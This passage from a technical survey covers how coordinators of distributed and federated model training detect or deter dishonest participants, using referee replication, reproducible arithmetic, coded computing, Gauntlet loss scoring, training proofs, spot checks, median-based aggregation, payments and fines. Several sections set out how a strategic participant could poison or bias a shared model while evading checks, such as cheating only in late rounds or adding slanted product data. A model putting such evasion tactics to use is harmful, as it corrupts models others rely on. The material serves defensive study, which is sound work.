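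Suppose two participants report different models after 1,000 training steps, and each has saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They send the referee a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the checkpoint changes. The hashes match at step 600 and differ at step 700. Both participants repeat those 100 steps with a checkpoint every ten, and the hashes match at 640 and differ at 650. They repeat those ten steps with a checkpoint at every step, and the referee finds the first difference at step 644. Each participant has repeated 110 steps, and the referee has only compared hashes.

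Step 644 consists of many operations, so the participants next send hashes that describe each one, including its inputs and outputs. If they disagree about which operation to perform or what its inputs were, the referee can settle the dispute using the model's specification and the earlier hashes. It has to compute something only if they agree on the inputs but not the output, and then it recomputes just one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

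More frequent checkpoints reduce the training that participants must repeat in a dispute, but they need more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Arun and colleagues estimate that with 20 checkpoints at each level, participants would repeat less than 6% of the training and need a few hundred gigabytes of storage. With 100 checkpoints, they would repeat about 1% but need a few terabytes.

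The referee always picks the correct result if at least one participant is honest. If all of them are dishonest, it accepts a wrong result, and if they agree on the same wrong result, no dispute arises. The coordinator should therefore avoid giving the same task to participants with a common owner or a common interest in the outcome.

### Honest computers that disagree

Two honest participants can also produce different results because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they add up in parallel, and different models of processor split them differently. Even the tiny differences that result change the hash.

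Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that makes every processor add in the same order. With RepOps, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer to train on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and 374% longer on one with 16 gigabytes. Since two participants do the same work, the total processor time with 40 gigabytes is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training. The version they tested also supports only 32-bit numbers and one processor per participant, whereas large models need many processors.

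They compare RepOps with a 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues, in which participants calculate with extra digits, round the results, and record the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. The 2024 method slows training by only 20% to 40%, but for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters the record takes up 18 megabytes per training step. The method also fails if an error is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

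A coordinator could avoid both methods by tolerating small differences. But a strategic participant could then use the whole tolerance to push the model in the same direction every round, unlike honest rounding errors, which have no consistent direction.

### Finding the liar by decoding

Coded computing provides redundancy without giving two participants the same task. The owner of the data mixes it into overlapping shares, and each participant works on one share. The owner can then reconstruct the answer from several different subsets of the results, and these reconstructions should all match.

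Suppose the owner wants to triple the numbers 1 and 3. It takes the line $1 + 2z$, which equals 1 at $z = 0$ and 3 at $z = 1$, and gives four participants the values at $z = 2, 3, 4, 5$ to triple, which are 5, 7, 9 and 11. The honest results, 15, 21, 27 and 33, lie on the line $3 + 6z$, whose values at 0 and 1 are the answers, 3 and 9. Any two honest results determine this line. If the participant at $z = 4$ returns 30 instead of 27, the three pairs of results that exclude the 30 still give the same line, but the three pairs that include it all give different ones, so the owner learns the right answer and who lied. If two of the four participants lied together, the two honest results would give one line and the two false ones another, and the owner could not tell which was right.

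Checking every combination takes too long when there are many participants. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) instead uses group testing, which was designed to find a few defective items in a large batch. The owner decodes overlapping pools of results and uses the pattern of failures to work out which participants are probably responsible. The number of pools required grows in proportion to the number of liars but only logarithmically with the number of participants.

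A neural network's calculations are not linear, so the reconstructions agree only approximately even when everyone is honest. In this method, the owner does a small sample of the work itself to measure how far honest reconstructions differ, and bases its threshold on the largest difference. The owner also adds random numbers to the shares, which limits what the participants can learn about its data.

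Martínez-Luaña and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits while some participants added noise to their results. Accuracy stayed at 62% to 63% without protection and was at least 96% in every round with it. This is good evidence that the protection works against sabotage, but weaker evidence that it works against a strategic participant, which could choose a distortion that stays below the threshold.

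### Scoring updates in open networks

In an open network, anyone can lend computers to a training run, often for payment. Duplicating every task would waste at least half of the computing power they lend. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a cheaper check called Gauntlet, which they built for the Templar network. A validator, the party that does the checking, applies one participant's update to the shared model and measures how far the loss falls:

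$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D).$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared model, $\Delta$ is the update, $D$ is a small batch of training data, and $\beta$ sets the size of the trial step. The validator does not need to know the best model or repeat the participant's training. Because the scores vary widely from round to round, it ranks the participants it has tested and combines the rankings into a long-term rating.

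Every update is visible to the whole network, so a participant could earn a good score by copying another participant's update. A participant could also register twice and send the same update under both names. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own batch in every round, and the validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that batch than on other data.

Suppose the shared model is 2, the mean of all the data, and a participant's batch has a mean of 2.4. Its honest update moves the model to 2.2. The loss, half the squared distance from the mean, falls from 0.08 to 0.02 on its own batch and rises from 0 to 0.02 on the other data, so the participant passes. If it instead copies an update computed from a batch with a mean of 1.6, the model moves to 1.8. The loss on the batch it should have used rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and the participant fails. A copier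 can pass by luck, but it should fail about as often as it passes. The validator keeps a running average of +1 for each pass and −1 for each failure, and multiplies the participant's rating by it, so a persistent copier has a score near zero.

The validator also runs quicker checks on a larger group of participants. It checks whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own copy of the shared model. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it by about three quarters.

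Templar used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators could score five participants, and the network averaged the updates of the 15 with the highest overall scores. Scoring only requires running the model forwards, which takes about a third of the computation of a training step. If each test batch were 1% as large as the data a participant trained on, measuring the loss before and after the update on two batches would take about 1.3% of the computation that participant used for training.

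*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes Gauntlet's largest run. The table compares that run with two other open runs from 2026, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) and Dendrite Holdings' model card *Teutonic-I 10B*.

| Run | Parameters | Participation | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | at least 70 participants, with 16.9 updates used per round on average | fall in loss on assigned and other data |
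| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines over 40 days | the participant's software, on entry |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | 2,163 contests over 70 days | loss of the whole model |

In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and the validator used an average of 16.9. The difference is not a count of cheats, because the validator rejected weak updates as well as suspected copies and never used more than 20. The finished model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B on standard tests, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to models that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. Scoring can therefore support a large run with strangers, but this run is not evidence that scoring would detect a subtle bias.

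Lidin and colleagues deliberately designed Gauntlet to let participants use data beyond their assigned share and tune their settings. They think some did, because the 1.2-billion-parameter model at first learned faster than a centrally trained baseline. A strategic participant could use this freedom to add articles that favour its products. Its update would probably still help most on the assigned batch, and a slight bias about a few products would hardly change the average loss on general text. The 2025 paper acknowledges that malicious participants may escape detection. One huge update could also do damage before the participant's score falls, so the network rescales updates to prevent any single one from dominating the average.

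Teutonic-I stopped assigning training data. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, left the network, and that others rebuilt it as a contest between complete models. Challengers could train the current best model in any way and on any data. A challenger won if its average loss on a shared set of examples was lower than the current best model's by a margin of 0.0015, with high statistical confidence.

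At this test's default significance level of 0.001, chance alone should account for at most about two of the 203 wins in 2,163 contests. But a challenger could still win with an update that combined a real improvement with a bias. A lower loss in the contest also did not guarantee a better model, since the model card lists the 191st winner as the best, although 12 later challengers won.

In Pluralis-8B, a participant cannot choose its objective by choosing its data, because the organisers run the first and last sections of the network. Each contributed machine holds only a middle section and receives intermediate results instead of text. The organisers' machines also average the parameters. A participant that got modified software past the entry check could still return false results. It could also overstate how many examples it has processed, which would increase its weight in the average,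 as in federated averaging.

### Proofs of training on private data

A coordinator cannot recompute an update without the participant's data, but it can ask for a proof of training. Before the run, the participant publishes a hash of its dataset, which commits it to those records without revealing them. With each update, it sends a cryptographic proof that the update results from the prescribed steps on the committed data. The coordinator can verify the proof without seeing the data.

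This rules out several attacks described earlier. A participant cannot multiply its gradient, send a constant answer, or switch from $m = 4$ to $m = 10$ during the run. It also cannot invent new data in response to each shared model, as the attackers in Bouaziz et al. did. If the proof covers the number of records, the participant cannot claim more records than it committed, though it could have padded the dataset with copies before committing it.

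However, the proof does not show that the records are true or representative. A participant that replaced half of its records with 16s before committing would still pass.

Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs also take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation being proved. For a network with 125 million parameters, they cite a proof that takes about 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days.

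Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. In Proof-of-Learning (2021), the participant saves checkpoints, and a verifier reruns the segments of training in which the parameters changed most. Proof-of-Training-Data (2024) checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of memorising the data it was supposedly just trained on. Arun and colleagues point out that neither has a rigorous guarantee and that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks. Both methods also require the verifier to have the data, so participants with private records would need an auditor they trust.

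### Checking a random share of the rounds

An auditor or coordinator with access to the data can save work by recomputing only some rounds. Suppose it checks each round with probability $p$, chosen independently and only after the participant has sent its update. If a recomputation always exposes a false update, the chance of catching a participant that cheats in $k$ rounds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 5\%$, the chance of detection is $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ when $k = 50$, but only 40% when $k = 10$. If each recomputation exposes a false update only half the time, perhaps because the coordinator has to tolerate rounding differences, the chance for 50 rounds falls to 72%.

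A strategic participant may need to cheat in only a few rounds. Suppose the three participants train by federated averaging with a step size of ½, as in the earlier example, and the shared model has reached 2. If the third participant computes its gradients as if $m = 10$ in only the last three rounds, the model moves to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75. The participant gets seven eighths of the full effect, and the coordinator has only a 14% chance of catching it.

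The same three false updates at the start of a long run would have almost no effect on the final model, because later honest rounds would correct them. The coordinator should therefore recompute a larger share of the late rounds, or all of them, or keep participants from knowing when the run will end. If the fine is large, even a small chance of detection may be enough to deter false updates.

Spot checks of private data, like proofs, cannot catch a participant that committed to misleading records before the run, whatever the value of $p$.

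## Limiting what a false report can gain

A coordinator that cannot tell a false report from an unusual but true one can still reduce the gain from lying. It can combine the reports using a rule that limits how much any one of them changes the result, or charge participants whose reports change the result a lot. Neither approach requires it to know who lied. Fines for lying do require detection, but the detection can be imperfect if the fine is large enough.

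### Clipping, trimming and the median

Clipping limits the length of each update. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a limit $c$, the server shortens it without changing its direction:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \min\!\Big(1, \frac{c}{\|\Delta\|}\Big)\,\Delta.$$

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes a design for banks and hospitals in which each participant clips its own update before sending it. A dishonest participant could skip that step, so the server would have to clip the updates again.

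Suppose the participants in the running example train by gradient steps and the third claims $m = 10$. If gradients are clipped at $c = 3$, the model settles at 2.5, as it does with a known bound on slopes. With $c = 1$ it settles at 2, where the gradients are 2, 0 and −8 and the clipped gradients are 1, 0 and −1. But a limit this low also distorts honest runs. If the true values of $m$ were 0, 1 and 5, the model would settle at 1, where the clipped gradients cancel, instead of at the joint optimum of 2.

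A clipped report still has the maximum permitted influence, however far away it is. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that this can bias the result, and that clipping around a central point fails when data differs greatly between participants and many reports are outliers. The paper proposes a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance, so that reports farther away have no influence, even if they are honest.

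The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest reports for each parameter and averages the rest. The share discarded at each end must be at least the share of participants the server expects to be dishonest. This limits the damage, but a participant can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose five participants want 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6, and the server drops one report at each end. Honest reports give 3. If the participant that wants 5 reports 100, the server drops the 100 instead of the 6, and the result rises to 3.33.

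The median removes this incentive when the participants choose a single number. In the running example, the third participant wants 4, but the median is 2 whether they report 4, 10 or any other number above 2. A report below 2 moves the median further from 4. Rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting are called strategyproof. Taking the median of the gradients gives the same result here, because the median of $x$, $x - 2$ and $x - 10$ is $x - 2$, which is zero at 2.

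With an even number of participants, a false report can still move the median to the value a participant wants. If only the participants with $m = 0$ and $m = 4$ took part, the usual convention would put the median halfway between them, at 2. The second participant could then move it to 4 by reporting 8. The standard remedy, which dates from 1980, is to add a fictitious report that nobody can change.

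The median gives the right answer in the running example partly because 0, 2 and 4 happen to be evenly spaced. If the participants honestly report 0, 2 and 10, the joint optimum is 4, but the median is still 2. The third participant then has no more influence on the result than if it had wanted 3.

The median can also underuse accurate reports. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that pools workers' judgements to fine-tune a language model. Even if all the workers are honest, the median gives too little weight to the most accurate one, and the resulting average loss does not shrink to zero over time. However, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a cautious version of the median makes honesty approximately the best policy for people who rate a model's answers.

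### Medians of many parameters

A server can take the median of each parameter separately. According to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), this rule is strategyproof when each participant wants the result to be as close as possible to its preferred point. However, participants in neural network training want a low loss, and the best value of one parameter usually depends on the others.

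Suppose two participants report (0, 0) and (0, 4), and a third has the loss $(x_1 + x_2 - 2)^2 + 0.1\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is smallest at (1, 1). If it reports (1, 1), the medians are (0, 1) and its loss is 1.1. It cannot change the first median, but it can compensate by reporting (1, 2), which raises the second median to 2 and reduces its loss to 0.4.

Taking a separate median for each coordinate can also produce a point that nobody would accept. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people dividing a budget, who each want to spend all of it on a different item. The median for every item is zero, so no item gets any money.

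The geometric median avoids this by treating each report as a single point. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the reports, $\sum_i \|z - x_i\|$. In the budget example it gives each item a third. Each participant in effect pulls on $z$ with the same force, whereas under ordinary averaging the force grows with distance, so no minority can move the geometric median arbitrarily far.

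But the geometric median is not strategyproof. Suppose one participant reports (0, 0), another reports a point extremely far to the right, and the third wants (0, 3.46). Each report pulls on the median with equal force, and three equal forces cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. If the third participant reports honestly, the median is at (1, 1.73), a distance of 2 from what it wants. If it reports (0, 5.20) instead, the median moves to (1.5, 2.60), only 1.73 away, so the honest distance is about 1.15 times the distance after the lie.

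El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this ratio has no upper limit across all possible sets of reports. The worst cases require the other reports to fall almost along a line and the strategic participant's preferred point to be in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to lie to be rare in practice. However, the best lie moves a participant's report closer to that line. If everyone lies this way, the reports become even more stretched along it, which strengthens the incentive to lie.

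They also proved a reassuring result for large groups. If the other reports come independently from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, then with high probability the ratio is at most about $1 + \alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \sup_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|x\|\,\|Hx\|}{x^T H x} - 1.$$

Here $H$ is the curvature matrix of the average distance to the reports, evaluated at the geometric median. If the curvature is equal in all directions, $\alpha$ is zero and lying gains nothing. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, $\alpha$ is at least 4.05, so the theorem does not rule out a fivefold improvement. A server could rescale the parameters to even out the curvature, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to find the right scaling.

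The theorem concerns a single vote on a vector. Participants in neural network training vote on a gradient in every round and want a good final model, so the theorem does not directly show how much they could gain by misreporting.

### The error that remains

Some methods guarantee only that the result will fall within a reasonable range. Sundaram and Gharesifard's rule of discarding neighbours' extreme values keeps the honest participants' estimates between the lowest and highest of their own optima. This is a weak guarantee if those optima are 0 and 100. The proof allows each participant up to $k$ lying neighbours, who may tell different participants different things, but it requires that of any two separate groups, at least one has a member with at least $2k+1$ neighbours outside its own group. A fully connected network would need at least five members to tolerate a single liar.

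This guarantee does not carry over to several parameters. Suppose one participant's objective is $\tfrac12(x^2 + 9y^2)$ and another's is $\tfrac12(9(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2)$. Their individual optima are (0, 0) and (1, 1), but their joint optimum is (0.9, 0.1), because each parameter ends up closer to the value preferred by the participant whose objective weights it more heavily. This point is not on the line between the two optima, so a rule that forced the result onto that line would give the wrong answer even if every participant were honest. This is why Kuwaranancharoen and colleagues settle for a region around the joint optimum.

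The unavoidable error described earlier assumes a single bound, $\zeta^2$, on how much honest gradients differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, instead use two numbers, $G$ and $B$, such that at every point

$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f_i - \nabla f\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the average objective of the honest participants. $G$ limits how much their gradients differ at the joint optimum, and $B$ allows for larger differences further away. If $k$ of the $N$ participants are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below

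$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{k}{N-(2+B^2)\,k}\;G^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of $f$. If $k/N$ reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, no guarantee is possible at all.

With ten participants and $B = 0$, the middle fraction is 0.33 if two are liars and 0.75 if three are. With $B = 1$, it is 0.5 if two are liars and 3 if three are, and no guarantee is possible if four are. The familiar rule that an honest majority is enough therefore fails when participants' objectives differ in steepness as well as in where they reach their minimum.

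The proof uses two equally small groups that care strongly about the result but want different ones, while everyone else is nearly indifferent. The honest optimum depends almost entirely on which of the two groups is honest, which the server has no way to determine. Hospitals that treat rare diseases could be in this position, since a few of them may hold nearly all the relevant data.

The target in these bounds excludes the liar's interests. If the liar is a strategic participant with a real interest, its true objective should arguably count too. Payments can in principle keep that interest in the target, because they are meant to get the participant to report it correctly.

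### Payments between neighbours

Chen and Wang designed a payment rule for decentralised gradient descent. After each round, every participant has sent its neighbours its latest parameters. For itself and for each neighbour, it then calculates

$$\Delta_i^t = \big\|\theta_i^{t+1} - 2\theta_i^t + \theta_i^{t-1}\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta_i^t$ is participant $i$'s parameter vector in round $t$. This is the squared change in its step from one round to the next. Participant $i$ then pays neighbour $j$ the amount

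$$P_{ij}^t = C_t\,(\Delta_i^t - \Delta_j^t),$$

and if the amount is negative, $j$ pays $i$. The price $C_t$ is fixed in advance. Both neighbours know all the parameters in the formula, so each can check the other's calculation. All the money goes from one participant to another, which makes the scheme budget-balanced: it needs no subsidy and leaves no surplus.

Chen and Wang use the change in the step rather than the step itself because the change shrinks faster as honest training goes on. Manipulation therefore accounts for a larger share of the change than of the step.

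The table applies the rule to the first round of the running example. All three participants receive one another's reports, start at 0 and use a step size of 0.1.

| Third participant | $\Delta$ of the three participants | Third participant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, $m = 4$ | 0, 0.04, 0.16 | $0.28\,C_t$ |
| Multiplies its gradient by 4 | 0, 0.04, 2.56 | $5.08\,C_t$ |
| Claims $m = 10$ | 0, 0.04, 1 | $1.96\,C_t$ |
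| Honest, $m = 10$ | 0, 0.04, 1 | $1.96\,C_t$ |

A participant that reports $m = 10$ has to pay whether it is lying or really has unusual data, so the payment does not show whether the report is true. It just makes the claim expensive, in the hope that only participants that really have that interest will pay.

The guarantee rests on a price that rises over time. Under Chen and Wang's conditions, a participant whose neighbours are honest does best by changing its gradient by at most $\delta\,(t+1)^{-r}$ in round $t$. The effect of that change is limited by the step size, which shrinks like $(t+1)^{-v}$. The total gain is therefore at most proportional to

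$$\delta\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (t+1)^{-(v+r)} \;\le\; \delta\,\frac{v+r}{v+r-1},$$

which is finite because they choose $v + r > 1$. With the values in their experiments, $v = 0.55$ and $r = 0.51$, the fraction is about 18. The total gain stays limited even if training never stops, and it can be made as small as desired by lowering $\delta$. A lower $\delta$ requires a higher price, however, which could drive some participants away.

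Chen and Wang prove that training still converges to the exact optimum and that the total gain from false reports is limited. Both theorems assume convex objectives, so neither covers a deep network.

The theorems also cover only participants who amplify their gradients or add random noise to them. With a single parameter, claiming $m = 10$ amplifies the gradient by a factor that changes as the model changes. At $x = 2$, the true gradient is −2 and the claimed one is −8. With many parameters, a participant who alters their data normally changes the direction of the gradient too, which the theorems do not cover. Chen and Wang also exclude saboteurs, who might earn money by sending very small gradients.

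In the experiments, five participants formed a ring, and two of them manipulated their gradients. The tasks were to recognise handwritten characters from FEMNIST and to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Without payments, the manipulators gained by amplifying their gradients and also by adding noise to them. The gain from noise is surprising, since their reward depended only on their own loss. When the price was high enough, honesty was the best choice, and the payments reduced the damage to the model's accuracy.

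These results are encouraging because the networks were not convex, but they do not test the theorem's price schedule. Under the formula used in the experiments, the price roughly doubles over 10,000 rounds, whereas the theorem requires it to grow about ten-thousandfold. It is also unclear how the scheme would work if most participants manipulated their gradients, since the guarantee assumes that everyone else is honest.

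### Payments through a server

Earlier schemes rely on a server to calculate the payments. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) considers firms that want a good model for themselves and bad ones for their rivals. In the simplest case, the firms estimate a common mean. Each firm can add noise to its report and later subtract that noise from the shared estimate, so adding more hurts only the others. Without payments, this case therefore has no stable outcome with a finite amount of noise.

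In Dorner and colleagues' scheme, the server charges each firm $C\,\|m_i - \bar m\|^2$, where $m_i$ is the firm's report and $\bar m$ is the average report, and divides the money among the other firms. Honest reporting by every firm is an equilibrium if $C$ exceeds $1/((N-1)^2 - 1)$, which is 1/80 for ten firms. Dorner and colleagues assume that the firms' data differ only randomly and that all the firms want the same answer, so honest firms pay nothing on average.

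In the running example, the participants want different answers, so the price has to be exactly right. Suppose the server averages the reported values of $m$, and one unit of cost is worth one unit of money. If the other two are honest, the third participant does best by reporting

$$m = \frac{10 + 6C}{1 + 6C}.$$

With no payments, the participant reports 10. At $C = \tfrac13$ it reports its true value, 4, and the other two have no reason to lie either. At $C = 1$ it reports about 2.3, because the larger penalty makes it understate its difference from the others. The right $C$ depends on how much the participants care about the result, which only they know. Even at $C = \tfrac13$, the two outer participants each pay ⅔ to the one in the middle, although all three are honest.

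Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server sends noisier results to firms whose reports are far from the average. A firm that ignored the server and relied entirely on its own data could not be punished this way, so it could add unlimited noise to its reports. The original theorem did not rule out this case. Dorner and colleagues discovered the gap while using a language model to try to formalise their results in the proof checker Lean, and added the condition that every firm relies at least slightly on the shared result.

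In the scheme of Chakarov and colleagues, the server charges

$$p_i = C_t\Big(\|m_i\|^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\|m_j\|^2\Big),$$

where $m_i$ is now the gradient that participant $i$ reports. Participants with longer gradients than average pay those with shorter ones. The limit they prove on each participant's total payment rises with the inequality of the data and, if that inequality stays fixed, falls in proportion to the number of participants.

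They tested the rule with three participants, one of which amplified its gradient. Payments removed the benefit of amplification on FEMNIST and Shakespeare. On a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, amplification hardly helped even without payments. When the server took the median of each parameter instead of the mean, amplification had a smaller effect and the payments still worked, so a coordinator could use both the median and payments.

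| Scheme | What participants want | What they pay for | Manipulation covered in training | Objectives covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorner and colleagues | a good model, and bad ones for rivals | distance from the average report | added noise | strongly convex |
| Chakarov and colleagues | mainly a model that fits their own data | longer gradients than others | amplification and noise | strongly convex |
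| Chen and Wang | a model that fits their own data | larger changes of step than neighbours | amplification and noise | convex |

Chen and Wang point out that in the two earlier schemes, the limit on a cheat's total gain grows without bound with the number of rounds. This matters less for a training run of known length.

All three schemes assume that participants weigh money against the quality of the model, but a state that wants a model to reflect its political views might pay almost any price. Other payment schemes have different aims. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), for example, describes one that rewards participants for doing the work at all, and assumes that each either makes an effort or doesn't.

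### When a fine deters

A fine can make up for imperfect detection. Suppose cheating is worth $G$ (now an amount of money), the coordinator catches a cheat with probability $p$, and a cheat that is caught loses its gain and pays a fine $F$. The expected profit from cheating is $(1-p)\,G - pF$. A participant that cares only about expected profit will be honest if

$$pF > (1-p)\,G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G.$$

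For $G = 100$ and $p = 0.6$, the fine must exceed about 67. If the cheat keeps its gain when caught, the condition becomes $F > G/p$, and the fine must exceed about 167. Low detection rates require much larger fines. A participant that sends three false updates near the end of a run with 5% spot checks has about a 14% chance of being caught. Even if it loses its gain when caught, the fine must exceed about six times that gain.

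False alarms make fines costly for honest participants. If the coordinator wrongly flags an honest participant with probability $q$, its expected cost is $qF$ per run. With a fine of 67 and $q = 5\%$, that is about 3.35, or about 30 in total for nine honest participants. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a participant that might be fined anyway has less reason to be honest. Comparing the expected profit from cheating with $-qF$ instead of zero gives

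$$F > \frac{(1-p)\,G}{p-q}.$$

| False-alarm rate $q$ | Smallest fine that deters | Expected cost to each honest participant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0 |
| 5% | 73 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 133 | 40 |
| 60% | none | – |

Some federated learning detectors flag about a third of participants when nobody cheats, so the third row is not far-fetched.

In the last row, the detector flags honest and dishonest participants equally often, so no fine can help. A consistent lie creates a similar problem even with a better detector, because a participant that falsely claims $m = 10$ is exactly as likely to be flagged as one whose $m$ really is 10. A fine that deters the liar therefore also punishes the honest participant. The coordinator could respond to a flag with an audit instead of an immediate fine. This would lower $q$ if the auditor could see evidence outside the messages, such as contracts or original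 records.

### Who could enforce payments

None of these formulas enforces payment. In Chen and Wang's method, participants can calculate what they owe without a third party, but a participant that expects to owe a lot could leave. Companies could sign a contract before training, pay deposits into an account held by a neutral party, and let an arbitrator settle disputes. The deposit must cover the largest fine, which may be several times the gain from cheating. In an open network, software could hold the deposits and withhold rewards automatically, but it would also penalise participants for false alarms unless they could appeal.

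Fines are harder to enforce among states, because usually no court can force them to pay. States could still leave deposits with an institution they all trust, or agree to exclude cheats from future training runs. Exclusion works like an additional fine, so if a flagged participant loses access to a model worth $V$ to it, only the sum $F + V$ has to exceed the threshold, not $F$ alone.

Under federated averaging, however, a participant excluded near the end of training may already have a nearly finished copy of the model, so it would lose little. If it aimed to bias the model everyone else uses, it would also keep that gain unless the others discarded or retrained the model. The coordinator could prevent the first problem by keeping part of the model on its own machines, as the organisers of Pluralis-8B do. Rival states would then have to agree on who runs those machines.
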